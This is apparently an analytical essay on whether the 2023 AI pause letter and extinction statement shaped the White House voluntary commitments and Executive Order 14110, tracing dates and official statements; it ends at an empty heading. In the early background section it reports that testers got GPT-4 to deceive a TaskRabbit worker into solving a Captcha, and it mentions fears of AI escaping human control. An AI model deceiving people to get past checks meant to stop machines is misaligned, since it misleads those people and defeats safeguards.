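# What the 2023 White House AI commitments and Executive Order 14110 owed to calls for a pause and warnings of extinction

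## The warnings, the two decisions and the question

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, and on 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, among many other things, required developers to report very large training runs to the government. The warnings may have led to both decisions, but this is hard to check because other events in the same few months could also have influenced Biden.

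### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the two warnings

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, and so can answer questions, draft letters and write computer code. Millions of people began using such chatbots within months. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a clearly stronger model.

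Part of the alarm concerned familiar harms. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported fears that the new systems would spread misinformation at scale or eliminate millions of white-collar jobs. The pace of development also worried people. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, recount how Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today" when his company launched a ChatGPT-powered version of its Bing search engine, while a Google manager declared a "Code Red" and the company began to rush AI products through review. Some researchers feared that GPT-4's successors would slip out of human control. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), staff cited OpenAI's own documentation, which described how testers had got GPT-4 to trick a worker on the odd-jobs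 site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep machines out.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Training one takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and this computing work is called compute. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run the model. Developers and outside testers look for dangers by red-teaming, which means trying to make the model do harm or fail.

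The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4 came out, called on all AI laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The stated reason was an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The letter also made a list of policy requests, which got much less notice than the pause.

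By 29 March, when Fortune (2023) covered the letter, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Few came from the leading AI companies. The early list was unreliable because someone shared the text before its embargo ended and others maliciously added false names. Later counts also differ. Struckman and Kupiec give over 50,000 signatures within two months, while the institute's own page gives 31,810, which is the safer figure.

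The signers' aims matter more here than their number. Struckman and Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". Many signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. The sample is small and self-selected, and it excludes everyone who declined to sign, but it suggests that the letter's success should not be judged by whether a pause followed.

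The 22-word extinction statement appeared on 30 May. Its signatories held that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger of extinction from AI, as it should with the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by the first day, according to Roose. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. It also lists the heads of the leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

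Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", since a short text could unite people who disagreed about remedies. The stated aim in the announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, was to bring such risks further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in politics without seeming eccentric. But Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, thought the brevity had attracted executives like Altman because it committed them to nothing that could limit their future options.

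### The commitments and the order

The seven companies at the White House on 21 July were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems before release (partly with independent experts), protect unreleased model weights, develop ways of marking AI-made content, and publish their systems' capabilities and limits. The promises were voluntary, and the fact sheet sets no penalty for breaking them. Eight more companies joined on 12 September. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials described the pledges as a "bridge to government action" and confirmed that an executive order was coming.

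The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text of Biden's order, begins with a list of risks that includes fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, stifled competition and threats to national security. It then sets out eight principles, on subjects including safety testing, workers' rights and privacy. The order's best-known provision covered "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health and safety. Companies developing them had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, their protection of model weights and their red-teaming results. Until the department set its own criteria, the reporting threshold for most models was 10^26 operations of training compute. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January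 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued, as a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records.

### Four ways the decisions could be related to the warnings

Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) made an early case that the campaigners had influenced policy. They had failed to win a pause, but they had "helped normalize" deep fears about AI; voters then voiced concern to pollsters, and the White House got technology executives to make safety commitments. Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the letter for the institute, was more careful in *The Pause Letter* (2024). He listed the order among the events that had happened amid "growing global alarm", but did not say that the letter produced it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which Aguirre co-wrote, treated expert statements such as the two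 warnings, governmental actions and opinion polls as signs that the perceived cost of uncontrolled AI is rising, but left open whether the statements led to the actions.

"Influence" could mean that the warnings caused a decision that nobody would otherwise have made, hastened one that was coming anyway, or shaped its contents. Each claim depends on what would have happened in 2023 without the warnings, which nobody can observe. Researchers can instead ask how the influence would have reached the White House and what evidence it would have left.

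Officials may simply have adopted something the campaigners asked for. If so, the request should be older than the provision that resembles it, and drafting records should show that the provision was added after someone in government had read the request or met the people who made it. Officials might also acknowledge the influence, or at least borrow the campaigners' vocabulary. The resemblance would have to be specific, because many people were asking for audits and safety testing in 2023. Biden's order also cites two earlier federal documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework, as steps to build on. An overlap with the pause letter is therefore weak evidence unless the letter was the most likely source. The pause was the one demand that clearly belonged to the campaigners, and Aguirre concedes that the companies never paused. The extinction statement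 asked for no particular policy, so officials had hardly anything to adopt from it.

Another possibility is an attention effect, in which the warnings made officials act sooner or on a larger scale without adopting what the campaigners wanted. This fits what the signers told Struckman and Kupiec, and what Hendrycks said he wanted. In that case, the policy texts need not resemble the warnings. The evidence would be a slow project speeding up within weeks of a warning, more senior people taking it over, or a deadline being brought forward. Officials would remember pressure, press coverage or a president who had started asking questions. Drafting records would show much the same content on a shorter timetable. Attention can also backfire. The investor Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter had damaged their credibility with AI developers.

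The influence could also have run through the companies. Amodei and Suleyman signed the extinction statement in May, and the photograph caption in *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) shows that both were in the room with Biden on 21 July. If so, we should find meetings and exchanged drafts between company staff and the White House, officials who cite the executives' fears as a reason to act, and a text close to what the companies already did or had offered to do. Signing the statement would also need to have made a difference. But Altman and Amodei had met Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris in May before the statement came out, and Altman had already asked the Senate for regulation. Perhaps the statement only made public a position that the executives were pressing in private. Meta also fits this explanation poorly,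 since it made the commitments although its leaders had not signed the statement.

Some critics make the same point more harshly. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference", and other researchers noted that some leading signatories ran AI companies and could have paused development on their own. If Bryson is right, the companies were exerting their influence through the statement.

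Alternatively, ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have alarmed campaigners and officials independently. We would then expect federal work on AI to start or accelerate between November 2022 and March 2023, before either warning. Officials would talk about the models, briefings and demonstrations. The commitments and the order would draw on earlier federal documents, and the drafting records would show the main provisions taking shape without campaigners' involvement. The institute's staff gave a hint of this in their FAQs, where they noted that another group, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, had asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases in the same week as the letter. People rarely prepare a request like that in a few days, so it was probably a separate response to the same products.

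These accounts are compatible. GPT-4 may have started the government's work and the letter may have sped it up, or the reporting duty and the provisions on workers may have different origins. That is a reason to ask about particular provisions and dates rather than the order as a whole.

### Why sequence and silence prove little

Evidence favours one explanation over another only so far as it was more likely under the first than under the second. In odds form:

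posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | influence) / P(evidence | common cause)

Both decisions came after the pause letter. If the letter influenced them, that order was certain, so the upper probability is 1. The order was also very likely if the letter and the decisions were independent reactions to a common cause, the same chatbot, because a non-profit can write a letter and gather signatures in weeks, while an executive order that assigns tasks to many departments takes months. If the lower probability is 0.9, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the ratio is about 1.1, and someone who began at even odds should move from 50 per cent to roughly 53.

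Dates are much better at ruling out influence than at establishing it. The extinction statement cannot have caused the White House meeting with company heads earlier in May 2023, and no provision that was in a draft before March 2023 can have come from the pause letter. A sudden change of pace just after a warning would be stronger evidence of influence than sequence alone, provided nothing else in the same weeks could explain it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) takes a similar approach to a related dispute over whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. For alleged effects of that talk, such as the prominence of technology executives in policy debates, it examines first whether the effect exists and then whether the talk caused it. The second test also applies to any claim that the warnings led to the order.

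Silence is also weak evidence that the warnings had no influence, because an influenced White House would have been nearly as likely to stay silent as an uninfluenced one. The July fact sheet mentions neither warning, but it is a list of the administration's own achievements, and such lists seldom credit petitions. A White House that was bargaining with AI companies also would not want to look as if their chief executives had frightened it into acting, and it had little to gain from crediting Musk. Some officials may not have known what had influenced them, if a warning reached them as a question from a superior or a worried relative.

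## The order of events

The White House took some public step on AI in each of the seven months between the pause letter and the order. Other federal work began before the letter. The table gives the sequence, with intervals counted from the date on the letter, 22 March, and from the extinction statement of 30 May.

| Date | Event | Days after the pause letter | Days after the extinction statement |
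|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2022 | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | | |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | | |
| 26 January 2023 | AI Risk Management Framework | | |
| February 2023 | Biden orders agencies to root out bias in AI | | |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | | |
| 22 March 2023 | Date on the pause letter (wide coverage by 29 March) | 0 | |
| 4 April 2023 | Biden discusses AI with his science council | 13 | |
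| April 2023 | Commerce Department asks for comments on AI accountability | 10 to 39 | |
| 4 May 2023 | New federal measures; company heads visit the White House | 43 | |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | 69 | 0 |
| 20 June 2023 | Biden meets AI experts in San Francisco | 90 | 21 |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make the voluntary commitments | 121 | 52 |
| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies join | 174 | 105 |
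| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order | 222 | 153 |

### Federal work before the pause letter

Before ChatGPT came out, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 73-page set of principles on safety, discrimination, privacy and transparency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, produced the AI Risk Management Framework, which offers organisations voluntary guidance on handling the dangers of AI. *Summer of AI Action*, a timeline from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the exact dates of both. In February 2023 Biden also signed an executive order on equity that told agencies to find and remove bias in the technology they use.

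Officials stressed that they had started early. On a press call on the evening of 3 May, one official told reporters that the administration had led on AI "since long before these newest generative AI products", according to the White House transcript. Harris made the same point in the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023). The early documents show that the government would have had some AI policy without the letter. They are weak evidence that it would have issued Executive Order 14110, because the Blueprint and the NIST framework were guidance and did not require developers to report anything.

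*From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a CNN article by Diamond published on 20 June 2023, reports that several people who had advised the White House on AI had worried, after the Blueprint, that the administration was paying the subject too little attention. A member of the National AI Advisory Committee described a "wake-up call" inside the government once ChatGPT became popular.

Federal work on AI clearly sped up in the spring of 2023. In the 169 days from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights to the pause letter, the government took four public steps: the Blueprint itself, the NIST framework, the February order and a plan for a national resource that would give researchers data and compute. In the 69 days from the letter to the extinction statement, it took five: the science council meeting, the Commerce Department's request for comment, a joint statement by four enforcement agencies,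 and packages of measures on 4 and 23 May. The average rose from one step every six weeks to one every two weeks. This count is crude because it gives a speech the same weight as a programme.

### From the letter to the meeting of 4 May

Some of the faster work had begun by the time the letter became news. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records her saying on 30 March, a day after the wide coverage, that a "comprehensive process" on AI was already under way. Officials could hardly have organised that overnight, but a press secretary facing an awkward question has good reason to make loose discussions sound like a process.

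Biden met the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside scientists, on 4 April. He said in his opening remarks, published in the White House's *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023), that technology companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. The rest of the discussion was private, Ambrose (2023) reported in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*. The meeting took place only six days after the letter, so it was probably scheduled before the letter made headlines. Its subject may also have been chosen by then, though that would have been easier to change than the date.

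The Commerce Department's request for comments on AI accountability followed the same month. It came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's summary, mentions it alongside a similar request from the White House science office. Staff have to write and clear a request before they publish it, so work on this one, too, probably began before the letter, though the date alone does not prove it.

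The announcements of 4 May were the largest step so far. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), the National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes, bringing the total to 25. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies spend and operate, would publish draft rules that summer for the government's own use of AI. Seven developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to let thousands of people test their models in August at DEF CON, a large hacker convention. The same day, Harris met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Biden dropped in and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger".

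If the pause letter caused anything on 4 May, 43 days later, it was probably the meeting. The letter almost certainly did not produce the institutes, because a science agency cannot invite proposals, judge them and award $140 million in six weeks. The rules for federal agencies also seem to predate the letter. On the press call the official traced much of that work to the February order, and Diamond called the guidance "long-awaited". Neither objection applies to the DEF CON test or the meeting. Officials can invite four executives to Washington at a few weeks' notice, and one official on the call believed that this was the first meeting with these chief executives, though another added that staff were in constant contact with AI companies.

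### The extinction statement and the commitments

Several subjects of the voluntary commitments were already on the White House's agenda when the extinction statement came out, 26 days after that meeting, so the statement cannot have put them there. On 4 May officials said that companies must make sure their products are safe before release, and they had arranged for outsiders to test the leading models. They also named cybersecurity and biosecurity as national security concerns, and had enlisted government experts to help AI companies protect their models and networks. The July fact sheet reproduced by AGORA also covers testing by independent experts, the same two dangers and the protection of model weights.

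The statement did not start the talks with the companies either. On the call of 3 May, the official said that many companies had spoken publicly about their responsibilities, and that she wanted to discuss how they would fulfil those pledges. On 9 June, ten days after the statement, the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said in a podcast interview that the companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now". Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) reported that he expected to announce them fairly soon. Diamond's sources gave July as the date, and the White House announced the commitments that month.

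In the 78 days between the May meeting and the announcement, the administration settled terms with seven companies and consulted 20 governments about the text, including Australia, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom. It seems more likely that officials were already well into this work when the extinction statement appeared on 30 May than that they started and finished it in the 52 days that followed.

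The statement could still have hurried them along or made the companies easier to persuade, but public events did not speed up after it. Three notable ones took place between 30 May and 21 July: the San Francisco meeting, a session that Harris held with consumer, labour and civil rights leaders, and the commitments themselves. That is one every two and a half weeks, slightly slower than in the weeks before the statement. Much of the work happened in private, so this is only modest evidence against such an effect. Officials in Washington were also alarmed before the statement appeared. On 19 May the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) told clients that federal policymakers had expressed "increasing alarm" after the success of ChatGPT and other advances.

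### When the White House first spoke of an order

Executive Order 14110 is harder to place in the sequence than the commitments, because its preparation became public only after both warnings. On the 3 May call, a reporter asked whether the meeting with company heads would lead to a push for legislation. The official spoke of a "comprehensive approach" and the need for Congress to act, but did not mention a new executive order on AI.

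The earliest public trace of a coming order is from 20 June. Diamond reported that officials were "urgently laying the groundwork" for policy actions that summer, "including executive orders", but would not give details. The same day, Boak (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs to debate the future*, that Zients's office was preparing a set of federal actions for the coming weeks. Biden was in San Francisco, meeting eight experts from universities and advocacy groups. In *Remarks by President Biden on Seizing the Opportunities and Managing the Risks* (White House, 2023), he listed the steps taken so far and did not mention a coming order. A day later the press office included CNN's line about executive orders in a round-up of coverage, *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (White House, 2023). This falls short of an announcement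 because it was a republished news report and referred to orders in the plural.

The announcement came a month later. On 20 July an official told reporters that the administration was "developing executive action now" (The Washington Times, 2023). In its fact sheet of 21 July, the administration said outright that it was developing an executive order. *Biden teases forthcoming executive order on AI*, Fung's CNN report from late September, also dates the first announcement to July. The White House's first announcement in its own name therefore came 52 days after the extinction statement, although its officials had disclosed the plan 21 days after the statement.

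Three weeks is long enough for a president to ask for an order and for his staff to mention it to a journalist. The extinction statement could therefore have led to the decision to write the order, though the dates nearly rule out that it led to the commitments. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer and a signatory of the statement, hosted a fundraiser for Biden the day before the San Francisco meeting. Signatories evidently had access to the president, but the fundraiser doesn't show what anyone said to him about AI.

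But officials usually start a project before they announce it. Diamond found that senior staff had been meeting on AI two or three times a week "since earlier this spring", which most naturally means before 30 May. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, describe months of meetings leading up to the drafting. If those meetings began around April, the staff may have started writing in June or later. Both warnings would then have been public before there was a text, and could have influenced it.

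The timetable gives little sign that a warning hurried the last stage. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from 21 July, Biden promised executive action "in the weeks ahead", and the order followed fourteen weeks later. Draft rules for federal agencies had been promised for the summer, but when the White House announced the second group of companies on 12 September, it still said only that the rules would come "soon". The United Kingdom's summit on AI safety is a simpler explanation for the final date. Harris said at the signing that she would leave for the summit the next day, and she could now present the order there as an American achievement. Biden and his aides had finished reviewing the text only the Thursday before, in a meeting that took 70 minutes instead of the planned 30.

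### GPT-4 and the letter

The change of pace in spring 2023 is the best sign in the chronology that something outside the government influenced it. But the two candidates, GPT-4 and the letter, came only eight days apart, so it is hard to tell from the timing which was responsible. The meeting of 4 May, for example, came 51 days after GPT-4 and 43 days after the letter.

Timing alone can't show whether the letter or GPT-4 prompted the 4 May meeting unless we know to within about a week how long the White House takes to react. Suppose, for illustration, that a reaction is most likely straight away and becomes less likely with time, with an average delay of six weeks. A meeting on 4 May is then about 1.2 times as likely if the letter prompted it as if GPT-4 did. If officials usually need two months, give or take three weeks, the ratio falls to about 0.8. Someone who began at even odds would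 put the probability that the letter prompted the meeting at 55 per cent on the first assumption and 44 per cent on the second. Nobody knows which assumption is nearer the truth, so the 43 days between the letter and the meeting provide almost no evidence either way.

The letter was partly a response to GPT-4, so the model may have affected the White House directly, through the letter, or both. Its influence in Washington may have started before its release. Sam Altman previewed the model to members of Congress at an off-the-record breakfast in January, according to the New York Times article *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*. A change of staff may also have mattered. Zients, whom several people credited with speeding up the work on AI, had become chief of staff only in February.

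A White House memo or calendar entry showing AI moving up the agenda between 14 March, when GPT-4 came out, and about 28 March, just before the letter became widely known, would suggest that the models, rather than the letter, raised its priority. The closest evidence is in Diamond's article. In early April, after watching ChatGPT turn a Supreme Court ruling into a Bruce Springsteen song, Biden reminded his aides that AI should be a top priority, which Diamond says had been clear inside the West Wing "for weeks". If that means at least two weeks, AI was a priority before most people had heard of the letter. But Diamond, a journalist, wrote the phrase in June, and "weeks" is imprecise for a gap of fifteen days.

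## What officials said when asked about the warnings

Reporters asked the White House about the pause letter on 30 March 2023 and about the extinction statement on the day it came out. Officials mostly responded by pointing to policies they already had, and none endorsed a pause in these exchanges. Vice President Harris said that AI might threaten human existence, but not until two days after Biden had signed the order.

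### The pause letter in the briefing room

On 30 March Peter Doocy, a Fox News correspondent, told press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks in AI and wanted the government to regulate it, and asked whether it would. Neither his question nor her reply mentioned the six-month halt. According to the White House transcript, she said that the letter raised a number of challenges "addressed directly" in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. That was partly true, since the Blueprint covers safety, but it is guidance from before ChatGPT and hardly addressed the letter's concern about the race to build successors to GPT-4.

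Doocy then brought up Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, Yudkowsky had just written that a six-month pause understated the danger, and he wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium. Doocy read out his prediction that otherwise "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and the room laughed. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. "We have seen the letter," she replied, adding that officials understood the signatories' concerns. Her reply did not answer Doocy's question, because Yudkowsky's complaint was that the letter asked for too little.

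The laughter is weak evidence of how the White House viewed the warning, because Doocy delivered the question as a joke and Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery and his "drama", not on whether Yudkowsky was right. Still, she evidently felt no need to have a position on human extinction. When Doocy asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she said that the administration was taking the subject "very seriously" and that she did not want to get ahead of its findings. During the exchange she mentioned a "comprehensive process" five times and the Blueprint three times. She confirmed that the White House had seen the letter but otherwise redirected the questions.

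### "Does President Biden agree?"

On the afternoon of 30 May, a reporter told Jean-Pierre that experts now ranked the extinction risk from AI with nuclear war and pandemics, and asked, "Does President Biden agree?" She neither agreed nor disagreed. According to the White House transcript, she called AI "one of the most powerful technologies" of the time and said that the country must first mitigate its risk to seize its opportunities. She then brought up the company heads' recent visit and their duty to make sure that products are safe before release.

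Jean-Pierre was repeating Biden almost word for word. Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks* (2023) reproduces his Twitter post of 4 May, in which he called AI "one of the most powerful tools of our time" and wrote that "to seize its opportunities, we must first mitigate its risks". She changed little except "tools", which became "technologies". On the press call of 3 May, according to the White House transcript, an official had already attributed nearly the same sentence to Biden and called it a "core principle" of the administration's work.

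By 30 May, the White House had been talking about mitigating risk for at least 27 days. Jean-Pierre's wording that day therefore does not show that she was echoing the extinction statement, which begins with the words "Mitigating the risk".

She also misidentified the signatories, calling the statement a letter from "Elon Musk and CEOs". She had probably confused it with the pause letter, which Musk had signed. Meyer noted that he was missing from the new list. The mistake is forgivable, since the statement was only hours old, but it suggests that she was giving the standard answer on AI and that nobody had yet worked out a response to this warning.

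John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, came closer to endorsing the extinction warning the next day. A reporter asked him whether the council took it seriously "at this point". According to the White House transcript, Kirby replied that the council, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan and the president had taken both the promise and the challenges of AI seriously "since coming into office". He mentioned the meeting with company heads, said there was promise and peril, and finished, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously."

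Kirby's "this" could mean the risk of extinction, because his "yes" answered the reporter's question, or AI in general, because everything he said between the question and the "yes" was about that. The general reading seems likelier, since he never used the word "extinction" or described any particular peril. On either reading, he acknowledged the warning without adopting it.

Someone had probably briefed Kirby on AI, though perhaps only with standard talking points. He answered the question about it without hesitation. That same day, he had no answer about a Chinese hacking campaign that Microsoft had reported the week before, and he sent questions about Bangladesh and the Chagos Islands to the State Department.

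The transcripts show no laughter at the question on either day. The Center for AI Safety had wanted people to be able to voice this fear without seeming eccentric, and in the briefing room they now could. That may be because of who had signed the statement, but it may also be because the reporters asked their questions seriously.

### The dangers that officials chose to name

Prepared remarks are a better guide than answers to what the administration wanted to talk about. On the call of 3 May a reporter asked about threats from AI, including "ways it can go haywire", which was a natural opening for someone worried about losing control of it. The official listed these main categories of risk:

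- safety and security, from autonomous vehicles to cyberattacks "and beyond"
- civil rights, such as bias in decisions about housing and jobs
- privacy, such as real-time surveillance
- trust in democracy, which deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) could damage
- jobs, including kinds of work that people had thought safe from automation

Extinction is not among them, though "and beyond" could include it. Another reporter asked which earlier technology had been as important as AI, and nobody on the call offered a comparison. The official looked ahead once, saying that dealing with present harms would provide a basis for responding to "much more powerful technologies" later. The White House (2023) summary of the next day's meeting likewise mentions "current and potential risks". So nearly four weeks before the extinction statement, officials were willing to discuss future dangers in general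 terms, but they presented them as a reason to start with the present ones.

Biden talked about AI in much the same way throughout the year. On 4 April, in *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers on Science*, Biden (2023) spoke of risks to society, the economy and national security, and of bias and disinformation. He compared AI to social media, which he said had harmed young people's mental health because it lacked safeguards. When a reporter asked him whether AI was dangerous, he replied, "It remains to be seen," and added, "It could be." The pause letter had been in the news for six days. His reply suggests that it had not convinced him that AI might kill everyone, but that he did not dismiss the worry either.

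When Biden announced the voluntary commitments on 21 July, he again named society, the economy and national security, added democracy and jobs, and returned to social media. Two signatories of the extinction statement, Amodei and Suleyman, were in the room, but he did not mention the statement. According to the White House transcript, he expected more technological change in the next ten years than in the last fifty, and called this "an astounding revelation to me". He did not say where he got the idea, but earlier in the same remarks he had described meeting the company heads and "some of America's top minds in technology", so it more likely came from conversations than from a petition.

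Biden's speech at the signing on 30 October was longer and more alarmed, but it was mostly about familiar problems. According to the White House transcript, he described fraudsters who can imitate a voice from a three-second recording, social media that AI makes more addictive for teenagers, and biased tools for choosing tenants and employees. The gravest dangers he named were chemical, biological and nuclear risks and attacks on critical infrastructure. He did not mention extinction or a pause, and he told his audience that they could meet the moment "with hope and not fear".

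Biden did sound like the campaigners in one line, when he said that the order would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them. The pause letter, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, said that nobody should develop powerful AI without first being confident that it would do good and that people could handle the dangers. Both put the burden of proof on the developer. But the letter called for that proof before a system was built, while Biden called for it before release, as regulators have long done with medicines. He also overstated what the order did. It required developers to report their test results but set no general safety test that a model had to pass before release.

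At the end he thanked the businesses and AI developers for "educating us on this". This may suggest that the companies influenced him more than the campaigners did, though some of the company heads had signed the extinction statement.

Biden's list of dangers in October was close to the official's list in May. It gave more prominence to weapons risks, but the White House had already named biosecurity as a concern on 4 May. The similarity is only weak evidence against the idea that the extinction statement changed how officials saw the danger, because a president speaking to the public would probably choose fraud and deepfakes as his examples whatever worried him in private.

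### Eight scientists and a call to slow down

Biden came closest to discussing the campaigners' main fear in a speech mostly about the armed forces. In his *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* on 1 June, two days after the extinction statement, Biden (2023) told the graduates he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office. "Some are very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning," he said. He did not say whether he agreed, and concluded only that "we've got a lot to deal with". Shortly before, he had called climate change an "existential threat".

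This acknowledgement is more specific than Kirby's, and it shows that Biden had heard about the danger in person. He credited scientists he had met rather than anything he had read, but he did not name them or say when they met. If some of them had signed one of the warnings, the campaign and the private advice came partly from the same people, and their effects would be hard to separate. If none had, Biden would have heard about the danger without either text.

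Jen Easterly, who directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, came closer to discussing a slowdown than any of these White House speakers. At an event in Washington on 31 May, according to VOA's *Key US Official Calls for Tech Companies to 'Do Something' About AI*, she told the signatories that if they really believed AI could lead to extinction, "let's come together and do something about it". She said the government was still trying to put a regulatory framework in place and that they should consider regulating themselves in the meantime: "Think about what you can do to slow this down."

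Easterly was at least open to going slower, but she did not weigh a pause on its merits. That would have meant asking whether the laboratories would obey one, what they would do with the six months and whether foreign competitors would catch up. The last question was an obvious one for her. Nextgov's *AI and China are ‘defining challenges of our time,’ CISA director says* (2023) reports that she paired the two subjects at the same event, but neither account reports her asking whether slowing American AI development would help China. Her remark reads more like a challenge to the signatories who ran the laboratories.

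Easterly was already alarmed about AI before the extinction statement appeared. Earlier in May she had told students at Vanderbilt University that AI would be "the most powerful weapon of our time", according to VOA, and had warned them about cyberattacks and terrorism. IT Brew's *CISA chief Jen Easterly warns AI is outpacing US's ability to regulate* (2023), published on 18 May, reports that she had also compared AI with nuclear weapons and complained that there were few legal controls on it. She, too, cited the Blueprint and the AI Risk Management Framework, but as possible forerunners of stricter regulation, whereas Jean-Pierre had offered the Blueprint as an answer in itself. The pause letter was already public when Easterly spoke at Vanderbilt and may have influenced her, but the extinction statement only gave her an occasion to say more.

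### Harris and the word "existential"

Harris (2023) spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the British summit on AI safety. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, she said that AI could enable cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and biological weapons that endanger millions. She said people called these threats existential because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity", and that they were "without question" profound and demanded global action.

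She then turned to other threats, which were already doing harm and which "to many people, also feel existential". When a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She suggested that disinformation was existential for democracy, and said that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of these dangers.

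Harris came closer than the other officials to adopting a warning. She accepted that the survival of humanity was at stake, which Jean-Pierre and Kirby had avoided saying. But both of her examples involved people using AI as a weapon. She did not mention AI escaping human control, which worried Yudkowsky and many who signed the pause letter. The extinction statement did not specify how AI might cause extinction, so she could agree with it and still disagree with them about what to fear. She also applied "existential" to a lost health plan, which took away the special priority that the campaigners wanted the word to carry.

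Some of the president's advisers shared Vice President Harris's concern about priorities. In October the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023) urged that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI", or crowd out discussion of its benefits. By autumn such arguments were evidently prominent enough in Washington that the committee and Harris both felt they had to respond. The warnings probably helped prompt these responses, although the approaching summit also gave Harris a reason to say what she meant by AI safety.

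### Claims to have acted first

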